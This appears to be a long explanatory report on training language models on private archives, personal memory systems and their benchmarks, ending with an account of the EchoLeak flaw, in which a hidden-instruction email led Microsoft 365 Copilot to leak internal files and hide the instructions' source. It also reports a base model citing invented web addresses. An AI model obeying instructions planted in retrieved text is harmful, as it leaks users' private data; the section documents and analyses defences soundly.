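On a set of news questions, the base model answered 81.4% of first research turns without calling any tool, and a typical answer of this kind cited seven web addresses, all invented. After the first round of DPO, it did so in 14.0% of them. A second round used pairs in which the better response searched and the worse one answered from memory.

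The model then went through reinforcement learning, in which it carried out whole research tasks and earned rewards partly for citations that supported its claims. A claim scored 1 if the cited source supported it, 0.5 if the source supported part of it, 0.1 if it had no citation, 0.05 if the source was irrelevant and 0 if the source contradicted it. In a comparison on 45 tasks, this training raised the average score for supported claims from 0.62 to 0.80, and completeness, the share of required points that a report covers, from 0.71 to 0.79. These gains came from practice in using the archive, with no further next-word training on its text.

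### Keeping the general abilities

Kardos-Nyheim (2026), in *How we built Thomson*, cites research that found instruction-following is the main ability that erodes when a model specialises. That would be bad for legal work, where an answer has to respect a format, a jurisdiction and a client's preferences. Chen and colleagues therefore guarded against forgetting at every stage. A third of the pretraining mix was general text, which served as replay. DPO included pairs on mathematics, science and safety, and the team dropped the usual separate supervised fine-tuning stage because it had caused rapid forgetting. After each stage they ran a small sample of public benchmarks to catch any decline.

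The most important safeguard was merging. After continued pretraining they averaged the new weights with the old ones:

θ_merged = (1 − λ) θ_before + λ θ_after

A small λ keeps the model close to where it started. Thede and colleagues used the same idea when they moved their models only a quarter of the way after each batch of Wikidata facts. Chen and colleagues varied the learning rate, the amount of text (20 to 200 billion tokens) and λ, and gave every resulting model the same post-training. The best models had been trained hard on the new text and then moved most of the way back toward where they started.

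The team also tried gentler training without merging, using adapters, lower learning rates and shorter runs. Each method reduced forgetting but reduced learning by about as much. After post-training, none of these models was better at law or general tasks than a model that had skipped continued pretraining. A firm that trains cautiously on its own documents may therefore pay for the computing without getting a better model.

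### A $450,000 run in a $40 million programme

The final run took about three weeks and 87,842 GPU-hours on Nvidia B200 chips. Chen and colleagues put its cost at under $450,000, or about $5 per GPU-hour. Reinforcement learning, which trained the model on tasks, used 57% of those hours, and continued pretraining, which trained it on text, used 41%.

The whole programme cost about $40 million, roughly 90 times as much as the final run. Most of that paid for research, infrastructure and experiments, some of which the company can reuse. Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that the core team had about 30 scientists and engineers and worked for two years. It also had access to more than 3,000 legal and tax experts at the company. According to Kardos-Nyheim, partner-level lawyers spent months writing rubrics that list what a correct answer to a hard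 research question must contain.

Much of the other work was preparing the archive. Staff had to find the material, check the rights to it, clean it and decide how much of each kind to use. Thomson has trained on less than 10% of the company's content so far. Kardos-Nyheim adds that the most valuable expertise lies in the choices editors make between a first draft and a published article, which they almost never write down. More training on the archive would not capture those choices.

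Training is also a recurring cost, because the company has changed Thomson's starting model many times as better open models appeared and must repeat at least part of the training each time.

### Scores before and after

The table compares Thomson with the model it started from and with Snowdon, the intermediate model.

| Chen and colleagues, score out of 100 | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
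| Legal average (ten tests) | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| Harvey's legal agent test | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| Tax | 81.9 | 79.3 | 85.1 |
| Instruction following | 85.6 | 87.3 | 91.4 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| General factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |

Thomson beat Qwen on all ten legal tests. Harvey's test, in which an agent completes legal assignments, accounts for nearly 30% of the rise in the legal average. Claude Opus 4.8, the best outside model that Chen and colleagues tested, had a legal average of 78.3 and scored 86.9 on Harvey's test, so Thomson had about caught up with a strong general model released a few months earlier.

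Some of the other score changes mean less than they seem to. The long-document score jumped at the Snowdon stage, which had nothing to do with long documents, so something may have gone wrong when the team tested Qwen. Without the long-document test, Qwen averages 76.0 on general tasks and Thomson 76.9. Three of the four points the model lost on coding were also gone by the Snowdon stage, before it was trained on any of the archive.

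Kardos-Nyheim calls the instruction-following score the clearest evidence that the training did not narrow the model. The score averages two benchmarks, IFEval and FollowBench. On IFEval, where a program checks each answer, Thomson scored slightly below Qwen, 89.9 against 91.4. Its higher average therefore came entirely from FollowBench, where a language model grades the answers. The team had also used the same FollowBench examples to monitor the model during training.

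It is also unclear whether factuality fell. Thomson and Qwen were level on recalling obscure facts, at 54.4 and 54.1, and on noticing that supplied documents contradict one another. By elimination, Thomson lost ground on noticing that the documents don't contain an answer, which would be a worrying weakness in a research assistant. But in a separate experiment Qwen scored 71.6 on factuality, which is below Thomson's 73.7 and almost 5 points below Qwen's own score on the other test of the same name.

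### Fifty-three research questions

*Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* (Hron and Schwarz, 2026) describes a test on 53 legal research questions written by the company's experts. The company's model, Thomson, searched Westlaw and Practical Law, while leading general models searched the open web. Language models graded the reports for completeness, using the experts' rubrics, and for factuality, meaning the share of claims that the cited sources support. Thomson scored 0.83 on factuality, according to Kardos-Nyheim, and the two general models scored 0.65 and 0.68. The completeness scores were close.

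This test compares two complete systems, so Thomson's lead could come from the model, the archive or both. The scoring may also have slightly lowered the web searchers' results, because the graders ignored any source they couldn't retrieve, and some websites block automated access.

Chen and colleagues ran what appears to be the same set of questions with the same search tools for every model.

| Chen and colleagues, legal research with the same tools | Factuality | Completeness |
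|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Snowdon | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Thomson | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

The base model's citations were as reliable as Thomson's when it could search the archive, and Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly better than Thomson on both measures. Thomson's advantage in factuality over the models that searched the web therefore seems to come mostly from the archive. Qwen's high score is surprising because the model so often skipped the search on news questions.

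Training helped more with completeness, where Thomson beat Qwen by 0.05 on the legal questions, 0.12 on tax and 0.08 on background questions for journalists. Its factuality was lower than Qwen's in all three fields, but only by 0.01 to 0.03.

### Does training add what access cannot?

Thomson Reuters (2026) announced that proprietary training and human expertise, applied to a strong foundation, give "gains that content access alone does not". The claim covers both the archive's text and the lawyers' judgments, and the published results only partly separate their effects.

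The experiments with merging come closest to isolating the effect of the text. A model trained heavily on the mix and then merged did better on both legal and general tests than one that skipped this stage, when both got the same post-training. That supports the claim, but a third of the mix was general text, and DatologyAI found in its own trials that better general text alone could raise scores on coding and reading. The team did not report a run on the general third only, or on public legal text. They also plotted the result on a standardised scale, so it is hard to tell how many points the archive added.

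A different experiment suggests that much of the gain did not come from new knowledge. Chen and colleagues had Qwen write three answers to each question and then combine them into one. This raised its average score over four groups of tests, three of them legal, from 65.1 to 71.2. Thomson scored 71.9 with a single answer, so Qwen closed about nine tenths of the gap without training on the archive, though it used four times as much computation per question. Combining answers can only bring out what a model already gets right some of the time, so on these tests the training had mostly made Qwen more reliable. Thomson also improved when it combined answers, to 73.9, which is 2.7 points above Qwen's combined score.

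Blind ratings by lawyers suggest the opposite. In one comparison, lawyers rated the full Thomson system's answers to legal questions against those of versions with fewer tools. The full system won 57% and lost 24% against a version that could search only news, but won 41% and lost 40% against a version with no tools. Lawyers apparently liked Thomson's answers from memory about as much as its researched ones, which suggests that the weights hold a good deal of useful law. They may also have preferred direct answers and not checked the citations. The comparison did not include Qwen, so it doesn't show how much of that law Qwen had before the training.

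The most useful missing test would compare two models with the same post-training and the same ability to search the archive, only one of which had continued pretraining on it. Without that test, the claim that this pretraining helps is plausible for completeness and unsupported for citations. Opus 4.8's scores count against the stronger version of the claim, since a general model with access to the content did at least as well as the specialised one.

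Nearly all these figures come from the company, which writes its own research questions and appears to have used its own attorney-editors as raters. SiliconANGLE's *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (2026) noted at the launch that outsiders had not yet extensively validated the results. The company has since released a smaller, 35-billion-weight version for academic and non-commercial use, so outsiders can now run some of the tests.

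### Where the company uses Thomson

Thomson handles about 5% to 10% of the model requests in CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' legal assistant, according to Lorica. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, along with smaller ones, handle the rest. Thomson is used mainly in a feature that goes through large sets of documents, such as the contracts of a firm that a client wants to buy, and fills in a table of what they contain.

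When Thomson answers questions about a customer's documents, the facts come from the context. If Wexcombe's lawyers upload 300 supplier contracts and ask for the renewal dates, Thomson has to read the dates from the files, as any other model would. Its training on Thomson Reuters' own material may help it recognise an unusual renewal clause. Thomson Reuters does not train on customers' data without their explicit consent.

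The company had reasons besides accuracy for building its own model. It controls the price, the release schedule and where the model runs. A specialised model that does one frequent task cheaply may be worth having even if a general model could do it equally well.

### Chip designers' questions at NVIDIA

An older project used text closer to ordinary private files. In *ChipNeMo*, Liu, Ene and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 models on about 23 billion tokens of internal documents, bug reports and design code from the chip maker NVIDIA. This training took 20,500 GPU-hours for the largest model, which has 70 billion weights, or about 1.2% of what Meta had needed to pretrain it. The models are long out of date, but the test is still valuable because the text really was private.

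NVIDIA's designers wrote 88 questions about chip specifications, testing and internal software. The retrieval system searched 1,800 documents, split into 67,000 short passages, and gave the model the eight best passages. Staff rated the answers on a seven-point scale. The table shows how far each set-up scored above Llama 2's ordinary chat model without retrieval.

| Liu and colleagues, points gained on a seven-point scale | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
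|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B chat model | 0 | 2.05 |
| ChipNeMo 70B | 3.31 | 3.87 |

Training alone raised scores more than retrieval alone, and adding retrieval to the trained model raised them by only another 0.56. GPT-4, which had not trained on NVIDIA's files, improved by 1.68 with retrieval but still scored below ChipNeMo. This was partly because the search often missed the right passage for questions that staff had not written from a particular passage. Liu and colleagues considered such questions more typical of what engineers ask. A 2026 agent that can search more than once would probably narrow the gap.

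Some of the improvement that the comparison attributes to training also has other sources. ChipNeMo's chat training included 302 examples about NVIDIA's designs. Changing only the chat training method moved the scores by 0.62, more than retrieval added to the finished model.

Liu and colleagues ran into the same obstacles as Thomson's team. Adapters raised a 13-billion-weight model's average on chip-related tests only from 47.1 to 49.6, while training all the weights raised it to 57.7. A model that had already learned to chat became useless after continued pretraining, so they started from the plain pretrained model and did the chat training afterwards. Thomson's team later used merging to train a finished chat model directly and keep most of its skills.

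### C3 AI's private programming system

C3 AI, a business software company, builds its products with a proprietary system of data types that doesn't appear in public code, so models trained on public code hadn't learned to program with it. Citing the company's account, Lorica reports that frontier models with retrieval alone passed 11% of an internal coding test. Adding agents and tools raised the pass rate to around 60%, but a response took about two minutes.

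C3 AI therefore trains its own models and has done so for five generations as better open models appeared. The two figures explain why it wanted to, but they don't measure what the training added. They suggest that retrieval works less well for a skill than for a fact. A buyer can learn when a contract renews from one clause, but a programmer using an unfamiliar system has to apply dozens of rules together, and a search may return only some of them. Even so, agents with tools closed more than half the gap to a perfect score without changing any weights, and current agents are probably faster and better.

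### OpenAI's exit from self-serve fine-tuning

Few firms can spend $40 million on a model. Until recently, a smaller firm could upload example questions and answers to OpenAI, pay for a training job and use the resulting model through the ordinary API. OpenAI is ending this service. A user's post on its developer forum, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes a company email that describes the change as "winding down" the fine-tuning platform.

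OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new organisations on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working on January 14 because OpenAI is retiring both models. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to some customers who ask its sales team to keep a retired model.

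This is a small loss for storing private facts. Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers was always a weak way to store them, as the experiments with invented biographies and unknown facts showed. It was better for teaching a model a firm's format, tone or way of sorting documents, and a firm can often get some of that from written instructions and a few examples in the context.

Firms that still want to train can rent chips and train an open model, or pay for a managed service. Reddit built a content moderation model with Amazon's Nova Forge, which supplies partly trained models and the equipment to continue training them. A CNBC report that Lorica cites put the price at $100,000 a year in December 2025. Either route also needs staff who can prepare the data and notice when the model gets worse at other tasks.

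## Assistants that remember one person

Thomson Reuters could spread the cost of its model over all its customers, but a personal assistant has to learn about each user separately, mostly from what that person types. Suppose Marta Quill, the Wexcombe buyer, uses a chatbot at home. In March she mentions that she lives in Leeds, and over the next few months she asks about recipes, train times and her daughter's school. In September she says the family has moved to Bristol. If she asks for a restaurant in January, the assistant should suggest one in Bristol, even if she doesn't name the city in that chat.

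### From conversations to notes

Most memory systems turn conversations into short written notes. *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes how this works in Mem0, a system often used for comparison. After each pair of messages, a language model picks out facts worth keeping, such as "Marta lives in Leeds". The system then looks up similar existing notes, and a second model call decides whether to add the new fact, update an old note or delete one. The notes go into a vector index like the one used for documents. When Marta asks something, the system searches the index and puts the closest notes in the context with her question.

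Some systems skip the search. Mastra's Observational Memory compresses the history into a dated log, keeps the whole log in the context and rewrites it when it grows too long. The model has all the notes for every question, but it has to read tens of thousands of tokens each time.

Searching a firm's documents is simpler in one respect, because other people have already written them and decided what to keep. *Learning to Remember*, a survey of the field (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), points out that a memory system must also decide what to store, when to revise it and when to drop it. The model has to choose what to store before it receives the user's later questions. If Marta mentions in passing that she has sold her car and the model doesn't note it, a system that searches only its notes can't recover the fact later.

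### What ChatGPT and Claude store

ChatGPT's first memory feature, released in April 2024, saved notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that writes memories from past chats, and in 2026 it released a much more capable version. In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a user asked for a dinner recommendation in Singapore, and the older system still treated the user as being there after the trip. The new process should rewrite a note about a planned visit as a note about a past one once the dates have passed.

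According to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*, OpenAI reports large gains on its own tests between the 2025 and 2026 versions of ChatGPT's memory. Recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, following preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy when the right answer changes over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. The time-dependent tests improved the most, but the 2026 version still failed about a quarter of them.

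Claude saves its memory as short files, one per topic, and updates them during a chat. Until 2026, it summarised conversations after they ended. On paid plans, Claude can also search the text of past chats, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
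|---|---|---|
| What the user can see | A summary that may leave out details, and sources under some answers | Every saved topic, in full |
| How to correct a fact | Edit the summary or saved memory, or say so in a chat | Edit the topic, or say so in a chat |
| What happens to memory after deleting a chat | A separate saved memory may remain | Memories made from the chat remain |
| Health, religion and similar topics | Can enter memory if the user shares them | Not saved unless the user turns this on |
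| How to keep a chat out of memory | Use a temporary chat | Use an incognito chat or turn memory off for that chat |

To remove a fact from ChatGPT completely, users need to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first shared the information, and any file or connected app that contains it, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring up the fact less often but does not delete the source. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. In Claude, deleting a topic would leave the original chat in place, where a search could still find the fact.

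### Scores on long conversations

Researchers mostly test this kind of memory with two benchmarks, LoCoMo and LongMemEval. LoCoMo has ten long conversations, each spread over many sessions, and about 1,500 questions. Some of the questions need a single fact, while others combine several facts or depend on dates. LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own history. In the common version, LongMemEval-S, each history is about 105,000 tokens long, according to *Mnemon* (2026). Some LongMemEval questions can't be answered from the history, and the model should say so.

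The people in both tests are invented, so a model can't already know where they live. This makes the tests a reasonable substitute for private conversations, though developers have had the questions since 2024 and may have tuned their systems to answer them.

Zhu and Wu report that their own system scored 95.6% on LongMemEval and 93.6% on LoCoMo, which are among the best results. The system keeps a timeline of events, a graph linking people and projects, and a set of curated notes. A separate agent searches each store and may cite only records it has opened. Accuracy varied by only 3.4 points across the eight language models they tried in the system, although the cost per question varied about thirtyfold.

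Other researchers get much lower scores on the same test. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the best memory system got 65.6% on LongMemEval with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the answering model and reasoning turned off. The same model scored 66.6% when it read the whole history instead. Scores depend heavily on the answering model, its settings and the rest of the set-up, so comparing scores from different papers is a poor way to tell which system has the better memory.

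### Notes compared with the original conversations

*Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed much of this uncertainty by giving six note-writing systems, including Mem0, the same answering model, Qwen3-30B. The paper compared them with a plain search of the original messages, which needs no notes.

When each note-writing system ran in its original configuration, the best scored 64.0% on LongMemEval-S. Plain search scored 63.2% with a small, old embedding model and 78.0% with a newer one. Several of the note-writing systems used the old model, so a developer who compared a new system only with search using that model could easily have concluded that the notes were helping.

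The answering model scored only 22.2% when it read the entire history. This is probably due to a weakness in that model, since DeepSeek scored three times as high when it did the same.

Zhou and colleagues then gave every method the same embedding model and limited the retrieved text to 1,000 tokens. For each kind of question, the table shows the best result from three versions of plain search and the best from six note-writing systems.

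| Zhou and colleagues, LongMemEval-S | Questions | Original messages | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact the user stated in one session | 64 | 98.4% | 90.6% |
| A fact the assistant stated in one session | 56 | 96.4% | 92.9% |
| A fact that changed | 72 | 88.9% | 79.2% |
| A preference | 30 | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| Facts from several sessions | 121 | 74.4% | 69.4% |
| Dates and durations | 127 | 69.3% | 68.5% |
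| No answer in the history | 30 | 70.0% | 76.7% |

Plain search won on every kind of question except unanswerable ones, even though taking the best of six note-writing systems favors the notes. On unanswerable questions, the notes led by two questions out of 30. The best note-writing system also led by 15 points on these questions in a second test, BEAM, so this advantage may be real.

Assistants now recall single facts well, but dates and facts spread over several sessions remain hard. If Marta asks how many times she has been to the dentist this year, the search has to find every visit, and one missed message makes the count wrong. *Mnemon* gives four sets of LongMemEval scores by question type, which range from 91% to 100% for a fact the user stated in one session but from 66% to 88% for questions that span several. On BEAM, a harder benchmark, the best methods scored only 37% on putting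 events in order.

To find out why notes did worse, Zhou and colleagues skipped the search step on BEAM and gave the model either the exact messages that held the evidence or the notes made from them. With two of the six systems, the model did almost as well from notes as from the original messages. With the other four it did substantially worse, so those notes had lost information needed to answer the questions. Searching also lowered scores. The two good systems scored 21 to 22 points lower when they had to find the notes themselves, and the score for plain search dropped by about as much.

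Writing notes also takes time. LightMem needed about six minutes of computing for one LongMemEval-S history, while A-Mem made nearly 1,000 model calls and took more than three and a half hours. With a very small answering model of 1.7 billion weights, though, notes did beat plain search on LongMemEval-S at every limit on retrieved text, so they may suit an assistant that runs on a phone.

These tests grade only the final answer. *MemOps* (2026) points out that a correct answer can come from an inconsistent memory. An assistant with notes that place Marta in both Leeds and Bristol could answer Bristol today and Leeds tomorrow. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) presents Memora, a test that also checks whether a system avoids using outdated facts.

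### An adapter that learns how someone writes

A developer could train a small adapter for each user instead of storing notes. This might help the assistant know facts, such as Marta's city, or write and choose as she would, for example by drafting an email in her tone. Most of the evidence for per-user adapters concerns the second use.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, collected abstracts by 100 researchers and Amazon reviews by 100 people, and sorted each person's texts into five periods. They trained an adapter for the model Gemma-3-4B on each period in turn and tested it on writing that person's next texts.

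The adapter trains only on the 30% of new texts with the highest score, where p is the average probability per token that a model gives the text. With the settings Kim and Kim used, the score simplifies to

S = 2 log p_base − log p_adapted

A text scores high if the plain model gives it a high probability but the user's adapted model gives it a low one. This selects changes in the person's writing and leaves out gibberish, which the plain model also gives a low probability. Training on the selected texts worked better than training on all the texts. Texts that the adapter still predicts badly go into a store of up to 50. For a new request, the system searches this store, and if it finds a close enough match, it averages the next-token probabilities with and without the retrieved text.

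| Kim and Kim, overlap with what the person wrote (ROUGE-L) | Abstracts | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.147 | 0.125 |
| Retrieval of past texts | 0.159 | 0.123 |
| Adapter alone | 0.155 | 0.125 |
| SPRInG, both combined | 0.190 | 0.142 |

By this measure, the adapter alone did no better than retrieval on abstracts and no better than the plain model on reviews. Most of the gain came from combining the adapter with retrieval. Part of that gain may be unrelated to style, because a researcher's next abstract often continues the subject of the last one. The texts come from real people but are public, so Gemma's training data may include some of them.

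### An adapter that follows preferences

*DPPM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's answers suit a particular user. Its system, Dual-Path Parametric Memory, starts from Doc-to-LoRA, the hypernetwork that turns a document into an adapter in one pass. The system splits a user's history into segments, and Doc-to-LoRA's encoder turns each segment t into vectors, one of which is q_t. The system must combine the q_t from all segments into a single vector before it can make the adapter.

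It does this in two ways. The first takes a weighted average of the segments, so a remark from the first week contributes directly, however long ago it was. But an average ignores order, so moving from Leeds to Bristol would look the same as moving from Bristol to Leeds. The second way therefore goes through the segments in order and keeps a running table, S. For each segment it computes a key k of length 1, reads the table's current prediction, q̂ = Sᵀk, and writes back part of the error:

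S ← S + k [β ⊙ (q_t − q̂)]ᵀ

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and β sets how much of the error to correct. Reading the table again with the same key gives (1 − β)q̂ + βq_t, so with β = 0.5 the stored value moves halfway to the new one. A learned mixture of the two results then becomes the adapter.

The system needs the average because a running table gradually loses old information. If each later segment cuts the remaining effect of an early remark by 10%, only 3% is left after 32 segments. Chen, Liu and colleagues measured this loss by changing one early preference and seeing how much the combined vector changed. After 32 more segments, their system kept 97% of the original effect in one test and 67% in another. RPMem, an earlier system that only updates in order, kept 27% and 12%.

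The study used two sets of questions. PersonaMem-v2 tests whether an answer fits the user's background and wishes, including requests to stop using a piece of information. PrefEval tests whether a model still follows a preference after 10, 70 or 300 turns of other conversation.

| Chen, Liu and colleagues, accuracy with Qwen3-4B | PersonaMem-v2 | PrefEval |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 28.5% | 37.7% |
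| Whole history in the context | 33.0% | 45.3% |
| Retrieval, ten closest passages | 32.5% | 58.0% |
| Mem0's notes | 30.5% | 75.5% |
| RPMem | 45.7% | 82.5% |
| Dual-Path Parametric Memory | 54.2% | 86.8% |
| Correct facts about the user, given as text | 61.1% | 93.5% |

The adapter beat every realistic text-based method by a wide margin. However, its memory modules trained on thousands of example questions from the same two tests, about other people or other topics, while the text-based methods apparently used the plain model. As with the questions about the events of 2024, some of the gain must come from learning what kind of answer scores well. The last row shows that the same model did better when it received the right facts as text than it did with the adapter, so a text-based method with better notes could still beat the adapter.

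Answers came about three times as fast as with retrieval, not counting the time to make the adapter or run the search. The test covered only models with 2 to 7 billion weights. Neither set of questions measures whether a model can recall a date or an address.

### Facts that expire

In *Some Memories Must Fade*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) tested facts, including some that stop being true. What someone had for breakfast matters for a day, while their profession can stay the same for years. They built a memory for Qwen3-1.7B that stores facts in the weights and lets old ones fade.

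The memory is an adapter of rank 32. Each fact trains only two of the 32 columns of the matrix B, and there are 496 possible pairs. A small controller network decides whether to store a fact, how many training steps to use and how long it should last. Between events, each column i shrinks according to

Bᵢ ← Bᵢ exp(−Δt / τᵢ)

where Δt is the number of days since the last event and τᵢ is the column's lifetime, from 25 to 20,000 days. After 100 days, a column with the shortest lifetime has 2% of its strength left, and one with the longest has 99.5%. A second adapter, trained beforehand, turns what remains into an answer, or into "Unknown" if the trace is too weak.

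Real personal histories are private, and even the people they describe couldn't say when each fact stopped being true. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh therefore had a language model invent 909 people's lives over two to four years, and replaced names with placeholders such as FRUIT_4 so that the model couldn't guess. The test questions covered both current and expired facts about 15 people the controller had not trained on, and a perfect score was 1.

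| Vijayvargiya and Lokesh | All kinds, averaged | Long-lasting facts | Revised facts | Brief facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, best method | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Retrieval, with a model managing the notes | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| The same, with a trained manager | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Adapter with fading | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

A model trained the ordinary way recalled 82% of the valid facts but never answered "Unknown" about an expired one. Fading solved much of that problem. But the adapter's lead over retrieval with a trained manager was 0.01, well within the margin of error, and retrieval was much better on brief facts.

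Retrieval scored highest when the researchers supplied how long each fact stays valid, reaching 0.64 with the small model and 0.82 with a model of 122 billion weights. Judging how long a fact stays valid seems to be harder than storing it. Text-based memory has an advantage here, because a stronger model can make that judgment without anyone retraining the store.

The adapter scores poorly on long-lasting facts because lifetimes are assigned to columns rather than facts, and each new fact resets the lifetime of the columns it uses. Each fact uses two of the 32 columns. Two randomly chosen pairs overlap about 12% of the time, so after 20 other facts, a given fact has only about a 7% chance of still having both its columns to itself. Reserving 32 extra columns for long-lasting facts raised recall of the valid ones from 34% to 75%, but doubled the adapter from 11 to 22 megabytes per user. For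 100 million users, even the smaller version would take up 1.1 petabytes. A thousand short notes per user would need roughly a hundredth of that.

### Moving from Leeds to Bristol

In a text-based memory, Marta's remark in March becomes the note "Lives in Leeds". When she mentions Bristol on September 12, the system finds the old note. Mem0 would overwrite it, which gives the right city but makes it impossible to answer "When did I move?" from the notes. Zep, another system that Zhu and Wu describe, keeps the old fact but marks it as no longer valid. A search of the original messages would find both remarks, and the model could use the dates to choose the later one.

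Marta moved away from Leeds in September, and in January she asks her assistant for "somewhere nice for dinner". Her question has little in common with the note about where she lives now, so a search might return only a note that she liked a Thai restaurant in Leeds. Including a short summary with her home city in every conversation would avoid this. The move also made the notes about her dentist and her daughter's school out of date, but Marta never said so, and the model has to infer that these details probably changed too.

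With the fading adapter, the March remark trains two columns to answer "Leeds", with a lifetime of 20,000 days, so by September 12 they have lost only about 1% of their strength. The system then has to send the new remark to the same two columns and train them to answer "Bristol" instead. If it chooses different columns because Marta worded the remark differently, the original pair still answers "Leeds", and the system may send the later question to either pair.

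Even if the update works, it may not last. Suppose that on October 2 Marta mentions what she had for lunch, and this fact shares one column with her city. The column's lifetime drops to 25 days, and by January 10 it has lost 98% of its strength. The assistant might then answer "Unknown" when asked about her city, although it hasn't changed.

Marta can open a list of notes, find "Lives in Leeds" and correct it, but she can't read 32 columns of numbers. To check those, she would have to ask the assistant where she lives, and its answer might not reflect everything it has stored. Han, Yu and colleagues rate memory in weights as the weakest kind for auditing and deletion, which matters more where the law gives people a right to have their data erased.

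## The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw of 2025: access, leaks and deletion

An assistant that can search a firm's mail and files also gives outsiders a new way to reach them. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams, answers questions from the documents, chats and emails that its user can open. In June 2025 the security startup Aim Security disclosed that a single email from outside could make Copilot leak this material. Aim Security called the flaw EchoLeak, and the public register of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

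### One email and no click

In the attack described in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), an outsider sent an innocent-looking email that contained hidden instructions for Copilot. Copilot read the email along with the recipient's other material, followed the instructions, pulled sensitive text from internal files and hid where the instructions had come from. The recipient didn't have to click on anything. Aim Labs, which found the flaw, says in its summary, *EchoLeak*, that the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files it had fetched.

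There is no sign that anyone used the flaw against a customer. Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the problem and that customers were unaffected. Its notice, copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and marks "Exploited" as "No". Cybersecurity Dive reported that Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, also knew of no evidence that attackers had targeted anyone, though Copilot's default settings had left most organisations at risk. Outsiders can't search Microsoft's logs, but Aim, which found the flaw, had no reason to play down the danger.

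Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and finished in June, which Gruss considered very slow. One reason was that this was a new kind of flaw. The public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, classes it as an injection, in which a system treats part of its data as a command. Databases have had injection flaws since the 1990s, and programmers largely solved them by sending commands and data separately. A language model has no separate channel for commands, because it receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved emails as one sequence of tokens.

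Training can make a model less likely to obey an instruction in an email, but some attempts can still succeed. If a model ignores 99% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 300 emails has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

It is safer to limit what a successful attack can do. Willison says in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the danger comes from combining private data, text from an attacker and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them stops this kind of leak. Microsoft lets firms stop Copilot from using external emails, but at Wexcombe that would also hide the message in which the castings supplier says there is no rush on the paperwork. Blocking the ways to send data out would take away less of Copilot's usefulness, though it is hard to find them all. Gruss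 said Microsoft had tried to block such attacks at several points and failed.

A stricter design separates planning from reading. One model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and a second model with no tools reads the untrusted text and returns only values, such as a date. An email can then supply a wrong date but can't add a step to the plan. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) works roughly this way. The design suits a request such as "find the renewal date in this contract", but it suits the agents in Eon's simulated company much less well, because they found hidden facts by using what they read in each record to choose where to look next.

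Similar flaws have kept appearing. In June 2026 The Next Web reported on SearchLeak, a flaw that could have exposed a user's emails, calendar and indexed files after one click on a genuine microsoft.com link. Microsoft has fully mitigated it, according to the company's *CVE-2026-42824*. In August 2026 Microsoft patched another Copilot flaw that also let an attacker extract data through a specially made web address, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

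### Who may read which record

Microsoft says Copilot can reach only what the signed-in user has permission to open. EchoLeak got around this protection without changing anyone's permissions, because Copilot read files on behalf of someone who was allowed to see them, then passed the contents to someone who wasn't. Permission checks are therefore necessary but can't prevent this kind of leak on their own.

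To apply them, a retrieval system has to store an access list with every chunk and use it during the search. Suppose Wexcombe's system instead found the 20 closest chunks and then removed those the buyer isn't allowed to open. If she can open 5% of the firm's files, and the rest are just as relevant, an average of only one chunk would remain. The access lists also have to change whenever the files' permissions do. Otherwise a buyer who moves to sales could still get purchasing records through the assistant. Microsoft says Copilot's search index follows the same user-based limits as the files, and Copilot returns an encrypted file only to a user with the right to view it.

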